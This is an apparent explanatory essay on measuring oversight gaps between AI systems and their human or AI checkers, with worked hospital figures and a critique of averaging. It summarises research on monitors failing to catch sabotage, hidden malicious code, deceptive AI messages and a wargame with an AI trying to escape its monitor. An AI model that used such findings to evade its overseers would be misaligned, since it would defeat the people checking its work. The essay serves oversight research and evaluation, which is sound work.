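# Combining domain-by-domain oversight gaps into a measure for deployment decisions

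## What an oversight gap is and why it is measured by domain

An oversight gap is the difference between the checking an AI system's work needs and the checking its overseers can give. Hospitals, companies and public offices now give AI systems work that people used to do, such as answering letters, writing software and suggesting treatments. The systems make mistakes in all of these tasks, and someone has to find the mistakes before they do damage. How often that person succeeds depends heavily on the kind of work, so an organisation deciding whether to deploy a system has to consider a separate gap for each kind.

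Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor what the system does and step in when something looks wrong. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems. Overseers may take over when the system fails, find and override its errors, or work with it so well that the pair does better than either alone, which is the hardest of the three. Finding errors matters most for oversight gaps. According to Gaube and colleagues, it works only if the errors are detectable, the overseer can spot them and the available remedies are effective.

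The overseer is whoever checks the AI's work, which may be one person, a team, or people assisted by other AI tools. In a hospital that uses AI to read brain scans, for instance, a senior radiologist might audit the diagnoses while a program flags the doubtful ones and a safety officer watches for a slow decline in quality. Some organisations also have one AI model audit another, and a few of the experiments described below tested this.

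Checking an AI system's work is no longer mostly a matter of time and attention once the system is better than the checker at some of the skills involved. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) describes the problem as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. Those skills vary from task to task, and so does the overseer's grasp of them. A pharmacist who would notice a tenfold overdose at once may have no idea whether a change to the appointment software will double-book an operating theatre. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports this unevenness in its data. On tasks about deceptive AI, people were comparatively often right where the model was wrong, while on tasks about bias, the model was often right where people were wrong. Oversight gaps are therefore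 measured by domain, which is a class of tasks that the people doing the measuring treat as one unit, such as drug dosing or code review.

Asking overseers where they feel unsure cannot replace measuring where they miss errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI coding agent whose code was correct, failed visibly, or contained a defect that the automatic checks missed. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, often while highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and some misread evidence of the defect.

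Researchers have measured the gap in at least four ways, and the measures can disagree about the same overseer and the same AI.

### Difference in accuracy

The simplest way to measure an oversight gap is to give the AI and the overseer the same questions separately, mark both against a trusted answer key, and subtract the overseer's score from the AI's. If the AI gets 90% right and the overseer 75%, the gap is 15 percentage points. If the questions were different, the gap might reflect a difference in difficulty.

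The accuracy gap doesn't depend on which questions each side got wrong. In an invented example, an AI answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Two overseers, Ana and Ben, also answer 80 correctly, so the accuracy gap is zero for both. Ana's correct answers consist of 78 that the AI got right and 2 that it got wrong. On the AI's other 18 errors, she gives the same wrong answer and has no reason to object, so she can catch only 2 of its 20 errors. Ben's correct answers consist of 62 that the AI got right and 18 that it got wrong, so he can catch 18 of the 20.

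A little algebra shows how loose the connection is. Let a be the AI's accuracy, r the overseer's accuracy on questions the AI got right, and w the overseer's accuracy on questions the AI got wrong. Then

overseer's accuracy = a × r + (1 − a) × w

The overseer and the AI are equally accurate when r = 1 − w(1 − a)/a. If the AI is right at least half the time, this condition can hold for any value of w from 0 to 1, so equal accuracy doesn't limit how many of the AI's errors the overseer misses. Real data can look much like Ana's. In the study by Shi and colleagues, committees of three people scored 62.5% against the AI's 65.3%, but were right on only 36.7% of the items the AI got wrong.

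Shared errors are a particular worry when the overseer relies on a second AI model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models agree when both are wrong, and found substantially higher correlation among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) used a similarity measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone, and also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. A helper model that matches the AI's accuracy may therefore share its mistakes and fail to catch them.

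Answering a question also differs from checking someone else's answer. A reader can spot a hole in a proof they could never have written, and a competent programmer can approve a plausible but incorrect program that they would have written correctly themselves.

### Miss rate and false-alarm rate

A more direct test is to show the overseer the AI's actual work, including some that the testers know is wrong. The miss rate is the share of the AI's errors that the overseer fails to catch. If Ana and Ben object whenever their own answer differs from the AI's, Ana's miss rate is 90% and Ben's is 10%.

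An overseer can get a miss rate of zero by rejecting everything, so the miss rate has to be read alongside the false-alarm rate, the share of the AI's correct work that the overseer rejects. Ana rejects 2 of the AI's 80 correct answers, or 2.5%. Ben rejects 18 of them, or 22.5%, which creates substantial extra work if someone has to redo each rejected answer.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows that an auditor with a very low miss rate can still have a high false-alarm rate. Five AI models audited restaurant recommendations in 19 tasks. Each recommendation either met all the customer's criteria or broke exactly one, and the auditors were always shown the review that exposed the violation. They caught at least 99% of the errors, but one of them also rejected 58% of the correct recommendations. That figure rose to 96% as the recommendations came with longer accounts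 of the checks supposedly behind them. Labelling each review with the restaurant it described sharply reduced these false alarms but did not eliminate them.

Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that psychologists use to study decisions made on noisy evidence, offers a way to read the two rates together. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to overseers. The theory separates sensitivity, which is how well someone can tell bad work from good, from response bias, which is how much evidence of a problem they want before they reject. The usual measure of sensitivity is

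d′ = z(1 − miss rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Someone who cannot tell good work from bad scores 0. Ana scores about 0.7 and Ben about 2.0, so Ben is much the better judge of the AI's work and his low miss rate is not just a result of objecting more often. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes the related point that the usual measures of accuracy and reliance can fail to reveal a shift in how much evidence people demand.

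In a small study with real people, Dong, Lin and Lee (*EduPanel*, 2026) asked 12 experts with teaching experience to review an AI's scores for teaching videos. The researchers had replaced some of the scores with wrong ones, 26 of which were usable in the analysis. The experts knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had tampered with its scores. They rated their agreement with each score from 1 to 5. Using these ratings to tell a randomly chosen planted error from a randomly chosen sound score would give the right answer about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, that corresponds to a d′ of about 1.0, which is between Ana's and Ben's.

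Even together, the two rates don't measure how often the AI errs, how much of the work it does or how much harm an uncaught error does. Measuring them also requires knowing where the errors are. Researchers usually plant errors for this reason, but planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones an AI makes. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes controlled studies in this field for relying mostly on artificial checking tasks and proxy measures. The criticism seems fair, although it is hard to see how to count misses in ordinary work without a second, better check of the same material.

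### Difference in Elo rating

Elo ratings come from chess. Each player has a number that goes up with wins and down with losses, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts who will win. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, borrowed the system for oversight by setting up games in which one AI model tries to get away with something and another tries to stop it. In one of the games, the first model hides a malicious function in a computer program and the second inspects the code. If O is the overseer's rating and A is the rating of the AI it oversees, then

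probability that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((A − O)/400))

The 10 and the 400 are arbitrary conventions from chess. With equal ratings, the overseer wins half the time. An overseer rated 200 points lower wins about 24% of the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins about 9%. The formula can also convert a win rate into a rating difference, so an overseer who wins 30% of games is rated about 147 points lower. Win rates depend only on the difference between ratings, so adding 100 points to every rating leaves them unchanged.

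Engels and colleagues gave each model two ratings per game, one as overseer and one as opponent, because a model may be good at hiding things and poor at finding them. They compared these ratings with a rating for the model's general ability. In their formula, a model's rating in a game is flat while the model is too weak to play, rises in a straight line as general ability increases, and flattens again once more ability brings no further benefit. The slope of the rise varied from game to game. In a debate game, where a judge hears two models argue opposite sides, greater general ability improved a model's rating as judge but not as debater. In the game with the hidden malicious code, general ability helped the attacker more than the inspector. The oversight gap therefore has to be measured on each task, because a single figure for how much smarter the AI is than its overseer does not determine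 it.

Elo works well for contests in which an opponent is trying to win, but most errors in billing or letter-writing are ordinary slips. Each game's rules define what counts as winning, and Elo does not measure how bad a defeat would be. A 200-point gap in two games therefore means the same odds of losing, but it does not mean the losses are equally bad. Engels and colleagues rated only AI models, and their ratings do not apply to a pharmacist or a billing clerk.

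### Oversight needed minus oversight achieved

The three measures so far cover how the overseer performs but not how much checking the work requires. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), which is about using AI to do AI research and development, takes both into account. It defines the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight the process needs (oversight demand) and how much it gets (oversight achieved). Demand rises when the AI makes more errors, when it produces more work to review and when the decisions have larger consequences.

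They distinguish both of these from oversight capacity, which is the ability to oversee. It includes the expertise to understand the work and the staff and tools to control it. An organisation can have this capacity and not use it, through negligence or to save money. For example, a company might have ten engineers who could review AI-written code properly, but who let most of it through unread in the week before a product launch. The company would achieve very little oversight that week despite its capacity.

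Two of the metrics that Chan and colleagues propose show the difference. The first measures capacity. A company instructs an AI system to sabotage research inside a sealed-off test environment and records the percentage of attempts that its safeguards detect, overall and by type of task. For the second, the company examines a random sample of finished AI work and records whether a person reviewed each piece, what defects it had, how serious they were and when they were found. Chan and colleagues regard this as a direct way to track the gap, though it misses defects that nobody finds.

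The broader definition has no unit of measurement. People disagree about how much safety is worth in lost time and money, and so about how much oversight is needed. Chan and colleagues avoid this disagreement by tracking changes in demand rather than its absolute level. With this method, we can tell that a gap has widened since last year, but not that the gap in drug dosing is three times the gap in billing, which is the kind of comparison a deployment decision needs.

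Their distinction between capacity and achievement is still useful for interpreting a miss rate. A pharmacist tested in a quiet room with an hour to spare shows capacity, but what the hospital will get is closer to the same pharmacist's performance at the end of a night shift. That performance is the better guide for deployment, so "the checking that overseers can give" is best taken to mean the checking they give under ordinary working conditions.

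### The gap profile and the hospital example

A gap profile lists the gap measured in each domain, with its uncertainty. The table below gives the figures for an invented hospital that is considering using a single AI system to write letters to patients, prepare bills, modify the scheduling software and recommend drug doses. Hospital staff would check the system's work in each domain.

| Domain (all figures invented) | Share of cases | AI error rate | Miss rate | Harm per uncaught error |
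|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 70% | 2% | 10% | 1 |
| Billing | 20% | 3% | 20% | 5 |
| Scheduling software | 9% | 4% | 30% | 20 |
| Drug doses | 1% | 2% | 80% | 1,000 |

Here we use the miss rate, the share of errors that staff don't catch, as the gap. If every error must be caught, the miss rate is exactly the shortfall, and its unit is the same in all four domains. The last column gives harm as a multiple of the harm from one uncaught error in a letter, so a wrong dose that reaches a patient is as bad as a thousand uncaught letter errors. For simplicity, we assume that the staff's false-alarm rate is low and about the same in every domain.

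The table also treats every rate as exact, but a hospital could only estimate them. Suppose the 80% miss rate for drug doses came from a trial in which staff caught 8 of 40 planted errors. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 90%. Waiting for real errors would be slow. Only 1 case in 100 is a dose, and the AI gets 1 dose in 50 wrong, so the hospital would need about 200,000 cases to see 40 dose errors.

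A director who has to approve or refuse the system may well want one number instead of four. A single number computed from the gap profile is called a scalar summary. It could be the average gap, the largest gap, or a sum that weights each gap by the harm it could let through. The director could also judge each domain separately. These choices can lead to different decisions for the same hospital, so someone has to choose which summary, if any, to base deployment on.

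## How much the gap varies between domains

An overseer's gaps vary widely between domains. In the largest study so far of safety-related judgements, people scored 10 percentage points below one AI model on one kind of task and more than 70 points above it on another. This variation makes the choice of summary important. If the gaps were about the same size in every domain, the average, the largest gap and the whole profile would all lead to the same decision.

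### People and AI on eight kinds of task

Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements on 3,957 questions from 416 people recruited through Prolific, a website where members of the public take part in paid research. The questions came from eight datasets in six domains: factual knowledge, values, unsafe actions by AI agents, deceptive AI, reasoning, and bias. At least three people answered each question without help, and their most common answer counted as the committee's answer.

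The committees were nearly as accurate overall as the AI, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the two often got different questions right. The committee alone was right on 12.7% of the questions and the AI alone on 15.5%, so someone who always knew which to believe would have scored 78.0%.

For each dataset, the table below compares people with Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, and then gives the difference between people and two stronger models, Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. A positive difference means that people did better. The accuracy gap defined earlier is this difference with the opposite sign.

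| Task (dataset) | People | Qwen | People minus Qwen | People minus Sonnet | People minus Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions that call for a web search (FACTS) | 80.4% | 7.9% | +72.5 | −1 | −9 |
| Spotting deceptive messages from an AI (Liar's Bench) | 46.9% | 36.9% | +10.0 | 0 | +4 |
| Cultural knowledge (CulturalBench) | 71.2% | 61.5% | +9.7 | −2 | +4 |
| Deciding whether a household robot should refuse a task (SafeAgentBench) | 84.7% | 76.9% | +7.8 | +6 | +1 |
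| Picking the reply that a user preferred (Attune) | 46.1% | 41.0% | +5.1 | −7 | −3 |
| Reasoning puzzles (BBEH-Safety) | 39.9% | 40.3% | −0.4 | −9 | −7 |
| Spotting sabotage in the record of an AI agent's work (SHADE-Arena) | 61.0% | 63.8% | −2.8 | −8 | −11 |
| Judging when differences between groups matter (Diff-Aware) | 37.9% | 48.3% | −10.4 | −47 | −34 |

The FACTS result, which accounts for most of the 11-point mean difference from Qwen, probably has more to do with tools than with judgement. One FACTS question asks for a Danish film director born exactly 24 years after a Danish singer-songwriter and 60 years after a Danish film producer. Few people or models could answer that from memory. Shi and colleagues let Sonnet and Gemini search the web for these questions. They don't say whether Qwen could, but its score of 7.9% suggests it couldn't. Sonnet scored 81.2% and Gemini 89.2%, so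 people had no advantage over either.

The people and the questions were essentially the same in all three comparisons, and only the AI changed. On Diff-Aware, people were 10 points behind Qwen and 47 behind Sonnet. An oversight gap is therefore specific to the overseer, the AI and the tools each has. A hospital that switches to a better model can't assume its old gap profile still holds, even if the staff and the work stay the same.

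As the example of Ana and Ben showed, a difference in accuracy is a poor guide to how many errors an overseer would catch. The published figures allow a rough estimate of the miss rate, assuming that people object whenever their own answer differs from the AI's. On FACTS, people were wrong on about 20% of the questions that Qwen got wrong. The figure was 40% for the household robot, 45% for sabotage, 48% for cultural knowledge, 64% for users' preferences, 67% for Diff-Aware, and 73% for both the reasoning puzzles and the deceptive messages. The true miss rate could be lower where a question has more than two possible answers, because people may reject the AI's wrong answer in favour of a different wrong one.

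These miss rates don't follow the order of the table. People beat Qwen by 10 points at spotting deceptive messages, yet they would have missed nearly three quarters of its errors on that task. They did slightly worse than Qwen at spotting sabotage, but would have missed less than half of its errors there.

### Variation within a single task

The gaps also vary within each dataset. On the SafeAgentBench household tasks that named the exact objects and actions involved, people correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only 2 that people accepted. Sonnet did better on the safe tasks, correctly accepting 15 that people refused, while people correctly accepted only 1 that Sonnet refused. On the cultural questions, which could have several true answers but usually had one, the gap depended on how many answers Sonnet marked as true. When it marked several,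 people were right in 96 of the 119 disagreements in which one side was right. When it marked exactly one, people were right in only 20 of 153 such disagreements.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, found a similar reversal in fact-checking. Their AI used a search engine to check 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. It judged 87.7% of them correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for majority votes. The researchers ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by the share of valid runs that agreed. On the 280 sentences where that share was 62% or less, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. The AI must therefore have been ahead on the other sentences, by roughly 92% to 82%. When people judged the low-confidence sentences and the AI judged the rest, 89.3% of the judgments were correct, better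 than either achieved alone.

This suggests an easy way to find where human checking is most useful, but it may not work in every domain. Shi and colleagues looked at questions on which Sonnet gave inconsistent answers over five attempts. When people and Sonnet disagreed on these questions, people were right more often about cultural knowledge (33 to 17), but Sonnet was right more often on reasoning puzzles (17 to 11). They also tested rules for deciding whose answer to use, across 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and form of assistance. Even the best rule for each combination did on average 0.3 points worse than always using whichever of the two was more accurate on that task.

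The gaps in a new set of tasks are also hard to predict from those in an old one. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) had earlier compared people and AI on a more general collection of tasks, and found that people were right and the AI was wrong on 8.9% of the questions. Shi and colleagues turned the patterns from that study into written rules about which questions suit people or AI, and had a language model apply them to the new tasks. On average, following the rules worked no better than giving every question to the AI.

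There are good reasons not to apply the table's numbers to a real workplace. The raters were members of the public, and a pharmacist checking doses should do much better. Shi and colleagues also chose datasets on which both people and AI make many mistakes. They excluded tasks on which a trial model scored 70% or more, including a code-inspection test on which it scored 95.8%, so the table leaves out work that AI has nearly mastered. The raters answered the questions themselves, which is a different task from checking an AI's answers. Some rows also rest on little data. Diff-Aware had only 58 test questions, so chance could explain the 10-point difference from Qwen, but it is very unlikely to explain the 47-point difference from Sonnet.

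### Assistance changes the gaps unevenly

Shi and colleagues also gave some raters AI assistance before they answered. In one version, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short supporting argument. In the other, Gemini split the question into smaller ones and answered those where its confidence was high, leaving the rest to the rater.

Neither version changed overall accuracy much. It was 62.5% without assistance, 61.7% with the list of answers and 64.5% with the smaller questions. On Diff-Aware, however, both raised accuracy by more than 30 points. The list of answers lowered accuracy by 26.3 points on FACTS and by 6.2 points on Liar's Bench. The assistants couldn't search the web, which may explain much of the drop on FACTS. People who might have looked up the answer instead saw three suggestions that a model had generated without looking anything up.

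The effect on error-catching was worse than the overall scores suggest. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, committees were right 36.7% of the time without assistance and 20.6% with Sonnet's list of answers. On questions that Sonnet got right, their accuracy rose by 7.3 points. Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the questions, so the change in overall accuracy was

0.653 × 7.3 − 0.347 × 16.1 ≈ −0.8 points

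The gain on the larger group of questions almost cancelled the loss on the smaller one. But an overseer's job is to find errors, and the committee was also wrong on 79.4% of Sonnet's errors with assistance, up from 63.3% without it. The results with Gemini were similar, with committees right on 36.2% of its errors without assistance and 21.8% with it. Assistance also made people more likely to approve detailed plans that would have made the household robot do something unsafe. They approved 10.3% of these plans without assistance, 18.8% with the list of answers and 15.1% with the smaller questions.

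One of the Liar's Bench questions shows how this can happen. A user asked an AI which statement about eating disorders matched the user's demographic group. The AI chose "statistically less likely", which assumed the user was male. When asked directly about the user's gender, it then said it had no information. All three unassisted raters recognised this as deceptive. Sonnet listed the correct reading but strongly favoured the view that the reply was truthful, and two of the three raters who saw its suggestions chose the wrong one. Across the Liar's Bench questions where Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another answer on its list was right, only 11% of the raters who picked from the list picked the right one. The raters couldn't see which answer Sonnet preferred, so they must have been responding to the arguments.

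These comparisons can't establish how much of the change the assistance caused. The researchers collected the assisted and unassisted answers in separate studies, and their records don't show that they assigned people at random. They also tested each form of assistance with only one model, so a difference between the two forms could be due to differences between Sonnet and Gemini.

Other experiments suggest that the form of assistance matters a great deal. Jain and colleagues tested nine forms on the fact-checking sentences their AI was least confident about. One form showed people the AI's search results and quotations from web pages, but not its verdict. This raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the hidden verdict was right. When the verdict was wrong, people scored 64.0%, against 61.5% without assistance, so the evidence did no detectable harm. Showing the AI's verdict and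 reasoning helped people more when the AI was right, but it also led them to repeat the AI's mistakes.

By a later round of the experiment, the raters had more practice, and their unassisted accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing them the evidence had been the best form of assistance, but it no longer made a measurable difference, and a display that included the AI's verdict and confidence made them less accurate. A gap measured with new staff may therefore be wrong a few months later, and so may a decision about which tools to give them.

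The same assistance can also help in one domain and fail in another. Shi and colleagues report that in an earlier study by Xu and colleagues, splitting a task into smaller questions helped with factual questions and reading comprehension but failed completely at detecting deception. The smaller questions covered what a conversation was about but not whether the AI in it was behaving suspiciously.

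### How gaps change as AI improves

All of these measurements describe particular models at one point in time. To predict how the gaps will change, Engels and colleagues compared models of different ability in the contests described earlier. They expected a model's rating in each game to follow the three-phase curve already mentioned:

- rating = L, if g is below g₁
- rating = L + s × (g − g₁), if g is between g₁ and g₂
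- rating = L + s × (g₂ − g₁), if g is above g₂

Here g is the model's general ability, L is the rating of a model too weak to play, and s is the number of points a model gains in the game for each point of general ability between g₁ and g₂. For general ability, the researchers used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They first tried the formula on a simple counting game with a known winning strategy. The ratings roughly followed the expected pattern, levelling off once the models found the strategy.

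They then fitted the formula to four oversight games, and the slopes differed a good deal:

- **Mafia.** Five villagers try to work out which player is secretly eliminating them. More general ability made models better in both roles, but it helped the villagers, who act as overseers, more than the player in hiding.
- **Debate.** Ability helped the judge but not the debaters, except on one of the four sets of questions, where it made little difference to either role.
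- **Code inspection.** Ability helped the attacker more than the inspector, mainly because abler models more often produced a program that still worked. Among the programs that did work, those by abler models were no harder to catch.
- **Wargame.** In a simulated AI company, one model plays an AI that is trying to escape and another plays its monitor. Ability helped the monitor and made little difference to the AI.

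A short calculation shows why these slopes matter. Let g be the overseer's general ability and let the AI be D points more able. Write s_A for the AI's slope in a game and s_O for the overseer's. If both are in the middle phase, the difference between their ratings is

A − O = c + s_A × D + (s_A − s_O) × g

where c depends on how far the rules favour one side. Take two invented games in which an AI and an overseer of equal general ability would be evenly matched, and give the AI a general lead of 200 points. If s_A is 0.2, the AI is 40 points ahead in the game and the overseer wins about 44% of the time. If s_A is 1.5, the AI is 300 points ahead and the overseer wins about 15% of the time. The same general lead thus produces a small gap in one domain and a large one in the other.

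The last term in the formula describes what happens when the AI and its overseer improve together. If the AI's slope is steeper, as in code inspection, the overseer falls further behind even though D stays the same, but it catches up if its own slope is steeper, as in debate. Gaps that are equal today can therefore spread apart as models improve.

Engels and colleagues also used the fitted lines to estimate how well nested oversight would work. A trusted model oversees one that is slightly more capable. If that succeeds, the second model becomes the trusted overseer of a third, and so on up to the AI that people want to use. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply, and two steps that each succeed 70% of the time give an overall success rate of 49%. Smaller steps are each more likely to succeed, but more of them are needed, and the researchers calculated the best number of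 steps for each game.

For an AI with a general lead of 400 points over the first overseer, the estimated success rate was 51.7% in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in code inspection and 9.4% in the wargame. The debate rate is barely better than guessing, because a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time. In the other three games, a player who acts at random almost never wins.

These percentages are best read as illustrations of how much oversight can vary between tasks. The games are simple, and the researchers told the models to deceive rather than studying models that had learned to. The estimates for nested oversight also assume that the steps are independent and that the fitted lines continue without levelling off. Engels and colleagues tested models that are now old, such as GPT-4o, so the slopes may have changed.

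### Why some work is easier to check

Much of the variation arises because some results are far easier to check than to produce. *Ascertaining Learning* (Osano, 2026), a paper on mathematics teaching, distinguishes bounded from unbounded checks. A bounded check takes little effort and doesn't require redoing the work. For example, someone who couldn't solve an equation can still substitute the proposed solution and see whether the two sides match. An unbounded check has no such shortcut. To decide whether a formula is the right one to describe a growing population, or whether a step in a proof is valid and not merely plausible, the checker needs nearly all the skill needed to do the work, and sometimes more.

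Most jobs include some work that is easy to check and some that is hard to check. In the hospital example, a clerk can check that the items on a bill add up to the total without knowing any medicine, but checking that the bill lists the right treatments is harder. A pharmacist can compare a dose with the usual range in seconds, which would catch a tenfold overdose. But a dose within the usual range may still be dangerous for a patient with failing kidneys, and to notice that, the pharmacist has to think through the case much as the prescriber should have. The easy check on doses could also make the staff too confident that a prescription is free of the errors this check can't detect.

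A small study of people overseeing an AI agent fits this pattern. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) had 12 employees of a large technology company supervise an agent that used a web browser for them. The final result was wrong in 1 of 9 attempts to put a particular pizza in a shopping cart, 5 of 10 attempts to list all the tuna appetizers on a recipe website, and 10 of 12 attempts to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Anyone can check a shopping cart by looking at it, but the only way to be sure that a list contains every recipe is to search the site again. These error rates aren't miss rates, because they also depend on how often the agent made a mistake.

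The recipe list is an example of an error of omission. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on AI in legal work, argues that reviewing a document can't reliably reveal such errors. A lawyer can look up a case that an AI cites and find that it doesn't exist. But if the AI has left out the most important case, nothing in the document points to it, so the lawyer has to redo the research to find it.

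AI checkers seem to have particular trouble with omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, and the 7 they all missed were omissions. Litvak didn't count false alarms, so a system that caught more errors may have just objected more often. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examined reviews of the instruction files that programmers write for AI coding agents. Missing content was the subject of 24.6% of human comments and 5.4% of AI comments.

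The evidence is less clear for human checkers. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught omissions about as often as plain errors, but they caught only a quarter to a third of either. An AI assistant could therefore be weak on the same errors where a human overseer most needs help.

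When one AI checks another, the kind of question also determines whether a stronger checker is worth having. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had a second model read a first model's answer and calculated how improbable the second model found it. Their main measure was

surprise = exp(−average of log p)

where p is the probability that the second model assigned to each successive piece of text in the answer. If every piece had a probability of one half, the surprise is 2, and if every piece had a probability of one in a hundred, it is 100. A high value suggests that the answer is wrong.

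On trivia questions, the second model's surprise was a better sign of a wrong answer when that model was much more accurate than the first. Given one wrong and one right answer, surprise was higher for the wrong one 78% of the time when the accuracy lead was large and 59% of the time when it was small. On multiple-choice exam questions, the size of the lead made no difference, and a model of similar size from another developer could do just as well. On school mathematics problems there was no clear trend. A likely explanation for the trivia result is that the second model needs knowledge that the first one lacks. All the models had at most 8 billion parameters, and today's leading models may behave differently.

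On the mathematics problems, redoing the work was a much better check than reading it. The second model's surprise on reading an answer distinguished wrong answers from right ones 62% of the time. When Gorbett and Jana had the second model solve each problem itself and compared the final answers, that method scored 90% on the same scale. On the exam questions, both methods scored about 75%. An organisation that relies on AI checkers may therefore need to pay for a full second attempt in some domains, while a quick reading does nearly as well in others.

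Qualified people can miss errors that are possible to spot. Dong and colleagues' study of teaching videos kept only planted errors that the experts could verify from the video, without outside knowledge of the subject. An error counted as caught if an expert rated their agreement with the AI's score 1 or 2 out of 5. By this measure, the experts caught 44% of the errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the sound scores. They caught larger errors more often, finding 29% of those that moved a score by two points on the five-point scale, 41% of those that moved it by three and 55% of those that moved it by four. These figures are rough because the study had so few experts and errors.

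The experts probably would have done worse on errors that required outside knowledge to spot. One video's narration placed DNA copying at the wrong stage of cell division. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they watched without assistance, and one commented that they didn't know enough biology to judge. The AI flagged the mistake. Noticing a bad score also didn't always lead to a correction. After seeing the AI's scores, the experts changed 21% of their own ratings where the AI's score was a planted error, and 17% where it was sound.

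## Averaging the gaps, and what an average hides

The most familiar way to turn a gap profile into one number is to average it. The hospital director could add up the four miss rates and divide by four, which gives every domain equal weight:

(10% + 20% + 30% + 80%) / 4 = 35%

The director could instead weight each miss rate by the domain's share of the hospital's cases:

0.70 × 10% + 0.20 × 20% + 0.09 × 30% + 0.01 × 80% = 14.5%

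Both averages have the same form. If x₁ to xₙ are the gaps in n domains, and w₁ to wₙ are weights that add up to 1, then

average gap = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The equal-weight average gives each domain a weight of 1/n, while the use-weighted average weights each domain by its share of cases. Drug doses get a quarter of the weight in the equal-weight average but a hundredth in the use-weighted one, which explains most of the difference between 35% and 14.5%.

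In 10,000 cases, the AI makes 140 errors in letters, 60 in bills, 36 in the scheduling software and 2 in drug doses. Staff miss about 38 of these 238 errors, or 16%, which is slightly higher than the use-weighted average of 14.5%. The two figures would be equal if the AI erred equally often in every domain.

The equal-weight average also depends on how the hospital divides its work into domains. If it split letters into appointment letters and discharge letters, each with a miss rate of 10%, the equal-weight average would fall to 30% even though nobody's checking had improved. The use-weighted average would stay at 14.5%.

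Suppose the hospital buys an assistance tool that highlights doubtful passages before staff check the AI's work. The tool helps staff check letters and bills but makes no difference when they check software. When they check drug doses, they start to trust whatever the tool leaves unmarked and miss more errors than before.

| Miss rate (all figures invented) | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
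| Letters | 10% | 2% |
| Billing | 20% | 10% |
| Scheduling software | 30% | 30% |
| Drug doses | 80% | 90% |
| **Equal-weight average** | 35% | 33% |
| **Use-weighted average** | 14.5% | 7.0% |

Both averages improve, and the use-weighted one falls by half. Staff would miss about 17 fewer errors in every 10,000 cases. But they would miss more of the dose errors, and by the hospital's own harm figures, those added misses would do more harm than the tool prevents. A director who saw only the averages would probably keep the tool.

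Real assistance can be just as uneven, as Shi and colleagues found when they gave people a list of possible answers.

### The case for averaging

One argument for an average is that it uses all the data. It changes whenever any gap changes, whereas a director who looked only at the largest gap would learn nothing about the other three domains. The change may be small, though. If staff went from missing 80% of dose errors to missing all of them, the use-weighted average would rise by only 0.2 points.

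Averages are also more stable than the numbers that go into them. Suppose the hospital tests its staff on 40 planted errors in each domain. The standard error (the typical size of chance variation) is then between 5 and 7 points for a single domain, but about 3 points for the equal-weight average, because lucky and unlucky results partly cancel out.

This helps when tests are small. With 40 planted errors in each trial, the hospital couldn't tell whether a rise from 80% to 90% in the share of dose errors missed was due to chance. To have a good chance of detecting that rise, it would need about 200 planted dose errors in each of two trials, one with the tool and one without. But a stable average doesn't make the dose figure any more certain. The improvement from 35% to 33% is also too small to distinguish from chance in tests of this size.

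A single number also makes it easier to track oversight over time. The director can plot it every three months to see whether it is going up or down, but the weights have to stay fixed for the comparison to work. If letters grew from 70% to 80% of cases while billing shrank from 20% to 10%, the use-weighted average would fall from 14.5% to 13.5% with no change in any miss rate. If every miss rate also rose by one percentage point, the average would return to 14.5% and hide the increase. The hospital can avoid this by keeping the first year's weights, but the average will then describe a mix of work that it no longer has.

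Finally, a defender of averages can argue that merging the gaps loses little if they rise and fall together. If better training or a better tool narrowed every gap by a similar amount, the average would track all of them. Most of the case for averaging depends on this premise, because the average can improve while the most dangerous gap worsens only if the gaps move in different directions, as they did with the tool in the example.

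### Whether gaps rise and fall together

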